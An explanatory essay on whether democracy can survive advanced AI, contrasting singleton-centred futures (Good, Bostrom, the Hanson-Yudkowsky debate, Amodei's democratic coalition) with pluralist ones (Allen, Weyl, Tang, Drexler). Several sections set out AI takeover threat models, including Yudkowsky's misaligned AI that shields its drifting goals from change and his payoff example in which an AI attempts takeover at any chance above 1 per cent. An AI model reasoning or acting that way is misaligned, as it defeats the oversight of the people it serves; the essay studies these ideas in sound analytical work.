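# Whether Democracy Can Survive Advanced AI, and How Pluralist and Singularity-Centred Futures Differ

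## What democracy and advanced AI mean in this debate

In this debate, democracy means a form of government in which citizens choose and remove their rulers, and advanced AI means technology that may come to do most of the mental work people now do. Political scientists, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether democracy can survive advanced AI and where the danger lies. *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, a collection of essays from the Journal of Democracy, shows the range of views. The political theorist Danielle Allen and the economist Glen Weyl fear that democracies will lose control of key state functions, or that a few people will amass political and economic power. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worries more about superhuman machines that no one can control, and thinks they could arrive within a few years. Aviv Ovadya wants democracies to reinvent their own infrastructure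 before it can no longer keep up with events. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, was more hopeful, arguing in January 2026 that the same technology could improve representation, citizen participation and the running of government.

The debate is partly about evidence, but people also mean quite different things by "democracy", "survive" and "AI". Someone who expects superhuman machines in 2027 is not really discussing the same problem as someone who expects them in 2050.

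### Democracy in form and in function

Democracy here means rule in which most adults can choose and remove those in power through fair elections, protected by rights, courts and a free press. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, measures these elements separately, using ratings from scholars and other country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the project's annual survey, describes the core of any democracy as electoral. This requires free, fair and recurring elections in which all adults can vote and parties can form and compete, with speech, media and civil society free enough to keep the contest reasonably level. In 1971, the political scientist Robert Dahl called much the same set of conditions "polyarchy".

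Liberal democracy adds restraints on whoever wins an election. The legislature and courts can check the executive, and the rule of law protects everyone's civil liberties equally. In a deliberative democracy, governments give public reasons for what they do and respect opposition and counterarguments instead of merely outvoting them.

A country can lose one of these parts and keep another. In the United States, V-Dem's rating of the legislature's constraints on the president fell by about a third in 2025 alone, while its ratings of the electoral components stayed stable.

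Democracy survives in form if elections, parliaments and courts continue to exist, and in function if citizens can still remove their rulers and change what the state does. Russia shows that a country can keep the form with little of the function. It has a parliament, a constitutional court and regular presidential elections. But before the election of March 2024, the authorities kept Boris Nadezhdin, who opposed the war in Ukraine, off the ballot. Alexei Navalny, the best-known opposition leader, died in prison that February, and the official count gave Vladimir Putin about 87 per cent of the vote. Nord and colleagues class Russia as an electoral autocracy, which is the most common type of regime in the world.

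The ability to remove rulers is only half of the functional test. V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy also requires that elected officials hold political power de facto, or in practice, and much of the argument about AI concerns this requirement. A country could count every vote honestly and still fail the test if decisions were made by software that elected officials could not overrule, or by a company they could not do without.

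### How far democracy had slipped already

Nord and colleagues counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. The Carnegie Endowment, using the previous year's data, gives 88 and 91. The difference of one country means little, because 21 countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95.

The longer-term change is harder to attribute to measurement. The number of liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025. The number of electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56 over the same period, as established democracies dropped into that category from the liberal one. The United States did so in 2025, for the first time in over fifty years. Forty-four countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic.

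The decline looks worse when measured by people than by countries. In the average country, the level of liberal democracy is back to where it stood in 1995. For the average person it is back to its 1978 level, because several of the most populous states have declined. About 74 per cent of humanity now lives in autocracies, and 7 per cent in liberal democracies. Using V-Dem's classification, Our World in Data finds that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of that drop, so the figure depends heavily on whether the experts have judged India correctly. The trend in country averages depends less on India.

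Advanced AI cannot be the only cause of the democratic decline, because the decline began before it. The population-weighted score peaked in 2003 and the country average in 2012, years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Governments that are dismantling democracy most often begin by censoring the media, and many go on to repress civil society. These methods are old and don't require a language model. The social-media ranking systems of the 2010s, a simpler kind of AI, may have contributed to the decline, and more capable systems may speed it up. But a forecaster who sees democracies weakening in the 2030s will have to ask how many would have weakened without advanced AI.

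### From the ultraintelligent machine to the singularity

"Advanced AI" means systems that match or exceed skilled people at most mental work. Superintelligence is the far end of this range, AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An AI that could replace a good tax lawyer, a good programmer and a good civil servant would count as advanced without being superintelligent, and it would already raise most of the political questions.

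The idea that intelligent machines might quickly lead to far more intelligent ones goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

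Good's step from "can design a better machine" to "explosion" needs the extra premise that each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not so much harder that the process stalls. If every gain in ability requires far more research than the last, machines can still design better machines, but progress settles to an ordinary pace or slows down. The current debate over whether AI will automate AI research is largely about this premise.

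In a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that once minds greater than human drive events, the models people use to predict the future will stop working, much as physical laws break down at the singularity inside a black hole. He expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the term "singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He based his version on long-running exponential trends in computing and other technologies, dated it to 2045, and expected humans to merge with their machines rather than be left behind.

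The intelligence explosion is a mechanism, and the singularity is the claim that the world would then change beyond what people can foresee. Superintelligence could arrive without either, through decades of steady work. A singularity wouldn't by itself settle who rules. It might or might not produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Allen and Weyl, a little confusingly, also use "singularity" for an extreme concentration of power, which people could bring about with much weaker machines.

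### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The most widely cited measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an AI model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time each task took a human. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

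By May 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the most capable models. That month, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR therefore needed harder tasks, and on 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the update's main result second-hand, from the news site The Information: models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

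A week-long horizon does not mean that a model can do any job for a week unsupervised. As of May, the tasks in the suite were mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR chose self-contained tasks whose success a computer can check. The human comparison is with a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who is slower than an employee who already knows the code. Performance also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of around that length it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

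The November update also covered work without a checkable answer, on which the models did worse. Asked to design new evaluations for METR's own staff, they produced none that the staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter more to a debate about government than the coding results do, because political decisions rarely have checkable answers.

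A second kind of evidence concerns the pace of improvement inside the companies. METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to figures on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up came from using AI in the work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they thought the true multiple might be anything from 1.3 to 3, and warned that their index could exaggerate real improvement because it too measures tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material before publication, took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders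 have to trust METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic and a METR researcher who both want to see far more evidence.

The technology writer Ramez Naam objects to this whole line of measurement in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it managing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. His finding and METR's do not strictly contradict each other, because he uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, and because AI could be improving quickly on tests but slowly in office work. Nobody has settled which finding better indicates when machines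 will be able to replace most skilled workers.

### When advanced AI might arrive

The long dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, in April and May 2026. The institute counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it is on the market and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming AGI does arrive, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, with the experts putting a quarter of the probability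 before about 2039.

The short dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and have changed quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported forecasts only slightly shorter than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. Five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected that milestone in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

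Different definitions explain some of the gap between the forecasts, but not most of it. An AI that excels at research inside one company is not yet AGI in the institute's sense. But automating all white-collar work is at least roughly as hard as meeting the institute's definition, and one group gives it roughly even odds within about thirteen months, while the other group's median forecast is more than two decades away.

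Neither set of numbers deserves much confidence. The panel answered before METR's November findings, and its forecasts were already too cautious. Its experts expected the best 80-per-cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview was at just over three hours in May. The AI Futures team published quickly and acknowledged that its modelling might contain errors. The largest reason for its new dates is METR's report, which contains redactions. The team infers an acceleration from that report that had less than a 4 per cent chance under even its most aggressive model in August. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, takes short timelines seriously in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

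How much time democracies have to adapt to advanced AI depends on which date is right. The United States is due to hold no presidential elections before the end of 2027. By 2050 it is due to hold six, and a country with that much time can rewrite its election laws, build new regulators and find out which of them work.

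## Futures decided by a single superintelligence

On one influential view, the elections that matter most are those held before superintelligence arrives. After that, the superintelligence or whoever controls it will decide what voters used to decide, perhaps permanently. People who hold this view disagree about whether the result would be wonderful or fatal, but they agree that a lead in AI, unlike one in cars or aircraft, could at some point let its holder overcome all opposition. Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage".

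### How a small lead could become decisive

The argument starts with AI systems taking over AI research. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that one generation of AI might be autonomously building the next within one or two years (*From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, a page of extracts from his essay). AI was by then doing 90 per cent of the programming behind Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But research also involves choosing which experiments are worth running and deciding what the results mean, and these tasks rarely have the checkable answers that current models handle best. The argument must therefore assume either that machines can do all of the research or that the part left to people won't delay the rest.

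Progress then has to speed up. Good's loop stalls if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. It could also stall for lack of chips, since a million automated researchers sharing the same computers might not get much more done than a thousand. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to develop the argument, sees no natural ceiling near the human level. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), he guessed that a mind free of false leads, silly ideas and bathroom breaks could do the thinking part of science at least a thousand times faster. He said the argument would still work if the explosion took two years rather than a week.

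Next, the leader has to pull away. A lead of a few months matters little if AI takes two years to double in ability, but a great deal if it takes a week. Yudkowsky's most extreme example was a state that is one day ahead in running human researchers as software. If advanced nanotechnology already existed, he suggested, the researchers might be running at a hundred thousand times human speed within an hour and a million times within two. The leader can pull away only if it can keep its improvements to itself and quickly turn intelligence into physical power. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* quotes two of Amodei's examples, an AI that can break into any computer system in the world and a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones. The hacking could begin at once because the computers already exist, but somebody would have to build the drones first.

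Finally, the holder has to stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, argues that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technological superiority to do this, but it might choose not to. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it did not prevent the Soviet Union from testing one in 1949. A government may be unwilling to attack a rival even when it expects to win, and rivals who expect an attack may act first.

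Yudkowsky thought that an AI with inhuman goals would have no such scruples. In his example, he gave it invented payoffs of 10 for sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the AI should attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent. The example shows why he did not expect fear of failure to restrain such an AI much.

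### Hanson's doubts about a runaway leader

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Hanson expected "brain emulations", software copies of human minds, to transform the economy. He agreed that if one AI could suddenly take over the world, it would be sensible to build a safe one first, but he doubted that one project would pull so far ahead of all the others.

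To test the idea, Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He thought the closest real case was that of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Although this was about as good a start as UberTool could hope for, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. If AI is similar, a leading project that works in secret will miss most of the insights it needs.

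Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when past wins make the next win easier. They shrink when information leaks, and when firms share standards or buy parts from each other. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly, he thought, because information about them leaked more easily.

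Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never did enough to help people make better tools. Engelbart could improve his team's software but not their brains, whereas an AI could redesign its own intelligence. He thought the better precedent was the rise of human intelligence, which left other apes no chance of catching up.

Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technological landscape. On smooth ground, nobody can take everything, even if nobody shares their discoveries. On steep ground, a leader who keeps its discoveries to itself will dominate, but sharing prevents this. Where there are cliffs, somebody can become able to take over the world even after everyone has tried to share. He put nanotechnology on the steep ground and AI at the cliffs. If he is right, an agreement among AI developers to publish their results would not be enough to keep power spread out.

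Hanson worried that talk of a winner who takes everything would give groups reason to refuse all cooperation, and so could bring about the conflict they fear. He thought governments habitually exaggerate the advantage of being first. Yudkowsky answered that he was describing the technology, not recommending a fight, but Hanson still thought announcing a plan to build a world-controlling AI would look to everyone else like a declaration of war. Hanson also pointed out that if the intelligence explosion took two years and people noticed after one, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

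In some respects, AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected than as Yudkowsky did. Companies sell their models while developing better ones, which lets rivals study them. Improvements have come largely from enormous amounts of data and computing power, whereas Yudkowsky expected deep insights into the architecture of minds to matter most. But his argument was about what happens once machines can do AI research by themselves, and evidence from before that point can't settle it. A company whose models did its research would also have a new reason to keep the best ones to itself.

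The two met again in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, to debate whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. This claim is weaker than the single-superintelligence view, because a company or country could dominate that large a share and still have to negotiate with everybody else.

### Bostrom's singleton

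If a leader gained a decisive advantage and used it fully, the result would be a singleton. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

Bostrom's term "singleton" covers a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced. A singleton could also exist without a ruler. If followers of a moral code favoured one another, outsiders might find it in their interest to join until the code governed everyone. A singleton could contain people with completely different aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its elected representatives could set its goals. A machine singleton might enforce a few background rules and otherwise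 be almost impossible to notice.

A singleton is compatible with democracy up to a point. Citizens of a world republic could vote out their government and change its policies, but they could not break away and set up a rival if the republic could defeat every threat to its supremacy.

Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve problems that independent powers may not be able to, because each acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. It could end arms races and prevent a scramble to colonise space that burns up the resources there, an outcome Hanson had modelled. If it existed before any one group won a decisive technological lead, it could share the benefits more fairly than the winner would. It could also stop competition from producing a population that is good at surviving and spreading but has lost what made life worth living. Yudkowsky felt more strongly about this than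 Bostrom, and found the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". Abolishing slavery everywhere, for instance, requires somebody who can stop people from keeping slaves, including conscious beings inside a computer.

Bostrom's first concern is that the singleton turns out badly. When a single state goes bad, its rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to better-run countries. A bad singleton has no rivals, and its people have no other country to move to or compare it with. Bostrom adds that some types of singleton would be heavily bureaucratic, and that trying to create one by force in a world of several strong powers could be very dangerous. With good enough surveillance and mind control, a singleton might also be permanently stable. This would be a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations cannot change.

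He nevertheless thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international organisations. That trend has not been smooth. The break-up of empires helped to raise United Nations membership from 51 states in 1945 to 193 today.

### The argument from a vulnerable world

Bostrom later gave a reason for strong central control that doesn't depend on anyone winning a race. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

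Nuclear weapons might have been easy enough for individuals to make, but a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city, and among billions of people a few hundred would probably have done it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he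 means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Protection against the whole range of black balls would require extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates this policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI screens the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a human officer. He estimates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

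The governance would bind democracies too. If one person with a home-made pathogen could kill billions, then in Bostrom's view a country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Its voters could still choose their government, but they couldn't opt out, and the authority above them wouldn't have to be one they had helped to elect. A single superpower would satisfy the hypothesis if it was dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

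In this argument, AI is a danger as well as a means of surveillance. In a race to build superintelligence, the leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. A world authority could stop the race.

Bostrom does not claim that all this would be worth it. He warns that the same systems could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters, and end political progress altogether if a bad ideology captured a world government. He suggests reducing the risk by designing the systems to need permission from several independent parties to operate. He argues that the chance of a black ball is one reason for stronger control, and that the strength of this reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. Nobody knows that probability, or the probability that a worldwide surveillance system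 would fall into the wrong hands, so we cannot use the argument to determine how much liberty to give up.

### Who would rule, and what citizens could still decide

Yudkowsky's default expectation was a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. In this scenario, researchers with a shallow understanding of their own system let it improve itself. Its goals drift as it does so, until it is clever enough to protect them from change, and from then on they stay fixed. It then uses everything within reach, including the atoms in human bodies, to pursue them. Citizens can therefore influence the outcome only before the takeover, by electing governments that ban or delay such systems or demand proof of safety.

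A benevolent superintelligence could leave people a great deal, but they might have little say in creating it. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection and act on whatever had the most coherent support, rather than on its programmers' politics. This would take everyone's values into account without a vote. Hanson objected that the programmers would still be choosing the procedure, and that many people would resent having it imposed on them. Yudkowsky replied that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

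Yudkowsky personally hoped for a superintelligence that would set up better rules for the world, fade into the background and disappear when people no longer needed it. Citizens could run their own affairs within those rules, but could change them or dismiss the superintelligence only with its permission. As a fallback, in case no AI could improve fast enough to take over, he imagined uploaded minds living under a constitutional operating system whose master account is controlled by majority vote. This system would also be a singleton, but its citizens would keep the final say.

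If a single state rules through superintelligence, a person's political power depends on whether they live in that state. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the 2008 debate, very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such technology to a private firm. He thought that a state with a lead and a loyal workforce of software minds could disarm the world's dictatorships. Before that happened, voters in a leading state that was democratic could elect the government that would make these choices, while voters elsewhere could only influence how their own governments bargained or resisted. Afterwards, even a perfectly democratic United States would rule the world on the votes of about 4 per cent of the world's people. Americans would keep their power only if no one at the top used the AI to take it from them.

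Amodei would rather have a coalition of democracies lead in AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes that they use powerful AI to gain military superiority and share the technology's benefits with countries that join them. Amodei calls this strategy the "entente", according to Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion*. By *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei was also worried about the coalition's own members. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He supports using it to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", but is more cautious about autonomous weapons because he fears that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

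The coalition would not necessarily be a singleton, since its members could quarrel or leave. It also gives voters more to decide than the other versions do. Before the transition, they can elect governments that control exports, regulate AI companies and limit military AI, though Amodei wrote in June 2026 that policymakers' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. Afterwards, citizens of member countries would still have elections, and allied governments might object if one member abolished its elections. People in the autocracies would have no vote on the coalition's plans for them.

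Tegmark, a physicist, considers the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's politics. If a coalition hurried to stay ahead and built a system it couldn't control, the misaligned AI would win the race. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, calls the strategy's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic. V-Dem's ratings lend some support to that complaint, because the coalition's most powerful member would presumably be the United States, which V-Dem stopped classing as a liberal democracy in 2025.

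## Futures shaped by many people and institutions

Pluralists think that power and knowledge should stay spread among many people and institutions. They don't want anyone, including Amodei's coalition of democracies, to gain a decisive lead in AI. Many of them also doubt that AI will produce a single system capable of ruling the world. They expect, or at least want, large numbers of people, organisations and AI systems to keep shaping events together.

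### From *How AI Fails Us* to *Plurality*

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Allen, Weyl and four others, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist James Evans, attacked the research programme of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. They objected that these companies judged machines by whether they could match or beat people, and aimed to build machines that worked without people. In practice this put much money and authority in the hands of a few engineers, because a machine looks more autonomous when fewer people have visibly contributed to it. Microsoft, which employed some of the seven, had put $1 billion into OpenAI's development of GPT-3 in a single year, for a staff of about 150. By their estimate, the Soviet Union had roughly the same ratio of investment to central planning staff in 1975. They suggested reading OpenAI's mission statement with "universal central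 planning" in place of "artificial general intelligence".

Siddarth and colleagues wanted funders to support technology that extends what people can do together. The heroes of their history of computing include J. C. R. Licklider, who funded the forerunner of the internet from within the US military, and Douglas Engelbart. They count Engelbart's laboratory as a success, whereas Hanson had used it as his example of a team that improved its own tools and still failed to get ahead of everyone else. Most of the founders of Xerox PARC, the research centre that developed much of modern personal computing, attended Engelbart's 1968 demonstration, and his ideas reached the public through them and then through Apple's Macintosh.

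The seven writers did not object to powerful software in itself. They praised AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because computers were already better than people at that task and the results help medical researchers.

Their claim that the pursuit of human-level, autonomous AI was unproductive has aged badly, since that pursuit has produced models that can finish a week's worth of a person's work. But their political worry doesn't depend on the pursuit failing, because who directs the money matters more if the AI works.

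Two months later, Weyl supplied a political philosophy in *Why I Am a Pluralist* (2022), which defines pluralism as recognising a diversity of social groups and helping them to flourish and cooperate. Pluralists about institutions treat groups as important in themselves, and deny that any one group, such as the nation or humanity as a whole, comes before the rest. Pluralists about knowledge deny that any single method can identify the best social order. Weyl points out that economics and sociology start from incompatible premises, and he sees no prospect of merging them into one science and no need to do so.

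One of Weyl's principles is that agreement across different groups should count for more than agreement within one. Suppose two proposals each win 60 votes out of 100, but one gets nearly all its votes from a single region while the other has supporters everywhere. Weyl would give more weight to the second.

Weyl admits that institutions based on groups have a mixed reputation. Lebanon divides political offices by religion, and under Mussolini the statistician Corrado Gini led the design of a system that replaced parliament with representation by industry. As safeguards, Weyl would require groups to answer to their own members and the list of recognised groups to change as society does. He thinks algorithms can help manage the complexity, but this leaves open who would control them.

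Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, turned this philosophy into a programme for technology in their book *Plurality* (2024), written with a community of contributors. In the chapter *A Widening Gulf*, they argue that AI has strengthened top-down control, blockchains have encouraged speculation and division, and democratic governments have largely stopped building information technology themselves. They want technology that helps people work together across their differences, and cite Taiwan's digital democracy as a leading example.

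### Claims about intelligence, power and steering

These writers combine three independent claims. One is that intelligence is social and takes many forms. Siddarth and colleagues note that anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly when they had no institutions for communicating and remembering collectively. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe the whole history of intelligence as social. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew, and a Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding the economy those accounts served.

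They also draw evidence from a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Evans and Agüera y Arcas were on the research team, which found that this reasoning resembled a debate in which different points of view questioned and corrected each other. By prompting and amplifying this debate, the team showed that it helped explain why such models do better on hard problems. Rewarding the models for correct answers was enough to produce more debate, although nobody had trained them to do it.

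This is decent evidence that reasoning benefits from disagreement, but weak evidence against a single superintelligence. The debate takes place inside one program, and one company can own the program and the computers it runs on. A million copies of a model that specialised, disagreed and checked each other's work would be a society in Evans's sense, and could still serve one government. Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton can contain any number of minds.

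The pluralist claim about power is that spreading it is good in itself, whether or not it makes government more efficient. Someone could hold this view and still think Yudkowsky was right about the technology, though they would then have more reason to be frightened. An engineer could also build AI as many specialist systems because that was cheaper, without caring who controlled them.

The remaining claim is that investment and institutions can steer technology. The internet is the best example, since universities helped build it with public money and open standards. Weyl and Tang think democracies have since squandered this influence. In most rich democracies, public spending on research has fallen as a share of the economy while business spending has grown. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, two of OpenAI's founders, say they first sought government funding and turned to private money only after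 repeated refusals.

The internet shows that governments can start a technology, but it is weaker evidence that they can redirect one once private investors have committed to it. Shrinking research budgets also leave governments less money to do so. Government steering doesn't necessarily lead towards pluralism, either. Weyl and Tang's examples of governments with ambitious technology strategies include China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

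### Collapse, singularity and the narrow corridor

*The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (Allen and Weyl, 2024) describes two opposite ways AI could end democratic government. In "collapse", generative models make deception so easy that fake documents, voices and people overwhelm the systems a democracy uses to establish who someone is and what has happened. Elections and offices may continue, but voters and officials can't trust the information they act on. In "singularity", as the paper uses the word, the cost of building the models and the race between their builders give a few companies or governments power that voters can't hold to account.

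Weyl and Tang place similar dangers on either side of a "narrow corridor", an idea they take from Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argued that liberty lasts only where a capable state faces a society strong enough to restrain it. People live with violence or restrictive customs if the state is too weak, and under a despot if society is too weak. A country stays in the corridor only if its state and society keep getting stronger together.

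*Plurality* adds that information technology is narrowing the corridor from both sides. Social media and cryptocurrencies weaken social ties and the law, while machine learning makes surveillance easier and lets small groups of engineers set rules for billions of people. Each threat can worsen the other. Authoritarian governments use social media to stir up conflict in democracies, and centralised platforms use AI to hold people's attention, which often helps misinformation spread. Weyl and Tang say they accept such broad criticisms "even when they are imperfectly supported by the available evidence".

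The corridor is a helpful metaphor because an obvious remedy for one danger can bring on the other. A government could fight impersonation by making everyone prove their identity to a central database before posting online, but it could then use the database for surveillance. It could fight concentration by making companies release their best models to everybody, but fraudsters would then have them too. The metaphor doesn't show how wide the corridor is or how close a government is to either wall.

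By 2026 Allen thought power was already concentrated. In an interview with Gultasli, *Prof. Allen*, she compares the period to America's Gilded Age, when industrial monopolies sought control over politics as well as markets, and calls for breaking up monopolies again. She worries most about the speed of the change. She says Musk put about half the world's satellites into space in five years and can now intervene directly in decisions between states. She thinks states can eventually win this struggle, as they did against the East India Company, because people still live in places and care about their communities. She also wants a bill of rights against the powers of AI.

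When Gultasli asked which reforms would let governments regulate AI on constitutional principles, Allen said the United States must first reduce the influence of money in politics and restore voting rights, because power currently lies with people "in bed with tech companies". She proposed no reforms specific to AI. So institutions can steer technology if citizens control the institutions. If tech companies had already captured a country's government, the country would need to free itself from their control before it could steer technology, and the companies would have an incentive to prevent this. Allen cites Europe's data-protection and AI laws as evidence that democracies can still regulate these firms.

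### Many actors and very powerful AI

Some writers think that even superhuman AI could be spread among many systems and owners. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described a version of Good's feedback loop that doesn't require a machine to redesign itself. He observed that AI research consists of separate tasks, such as collecting data and designing, training and testing models, and that companies can automate them one at a time. Research would then speed up across a whole industry rather than inside one mind. Customers would buy "comprehensive AI services", each with a limited job, and one of these jobs would be building new services. A service that designs bridges, for example, would need no goals beyond finishing the design.

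The weak point in Drexler's proposal is the demand for agents, AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision. A company that waits for its staff to connect one service to the next will be slower than a rival that lets an AI run the whole project. It therefore has a reason to build the agents Drexler hoped to avoid, and the week-long tasks of late 2026 are a step in that direction.

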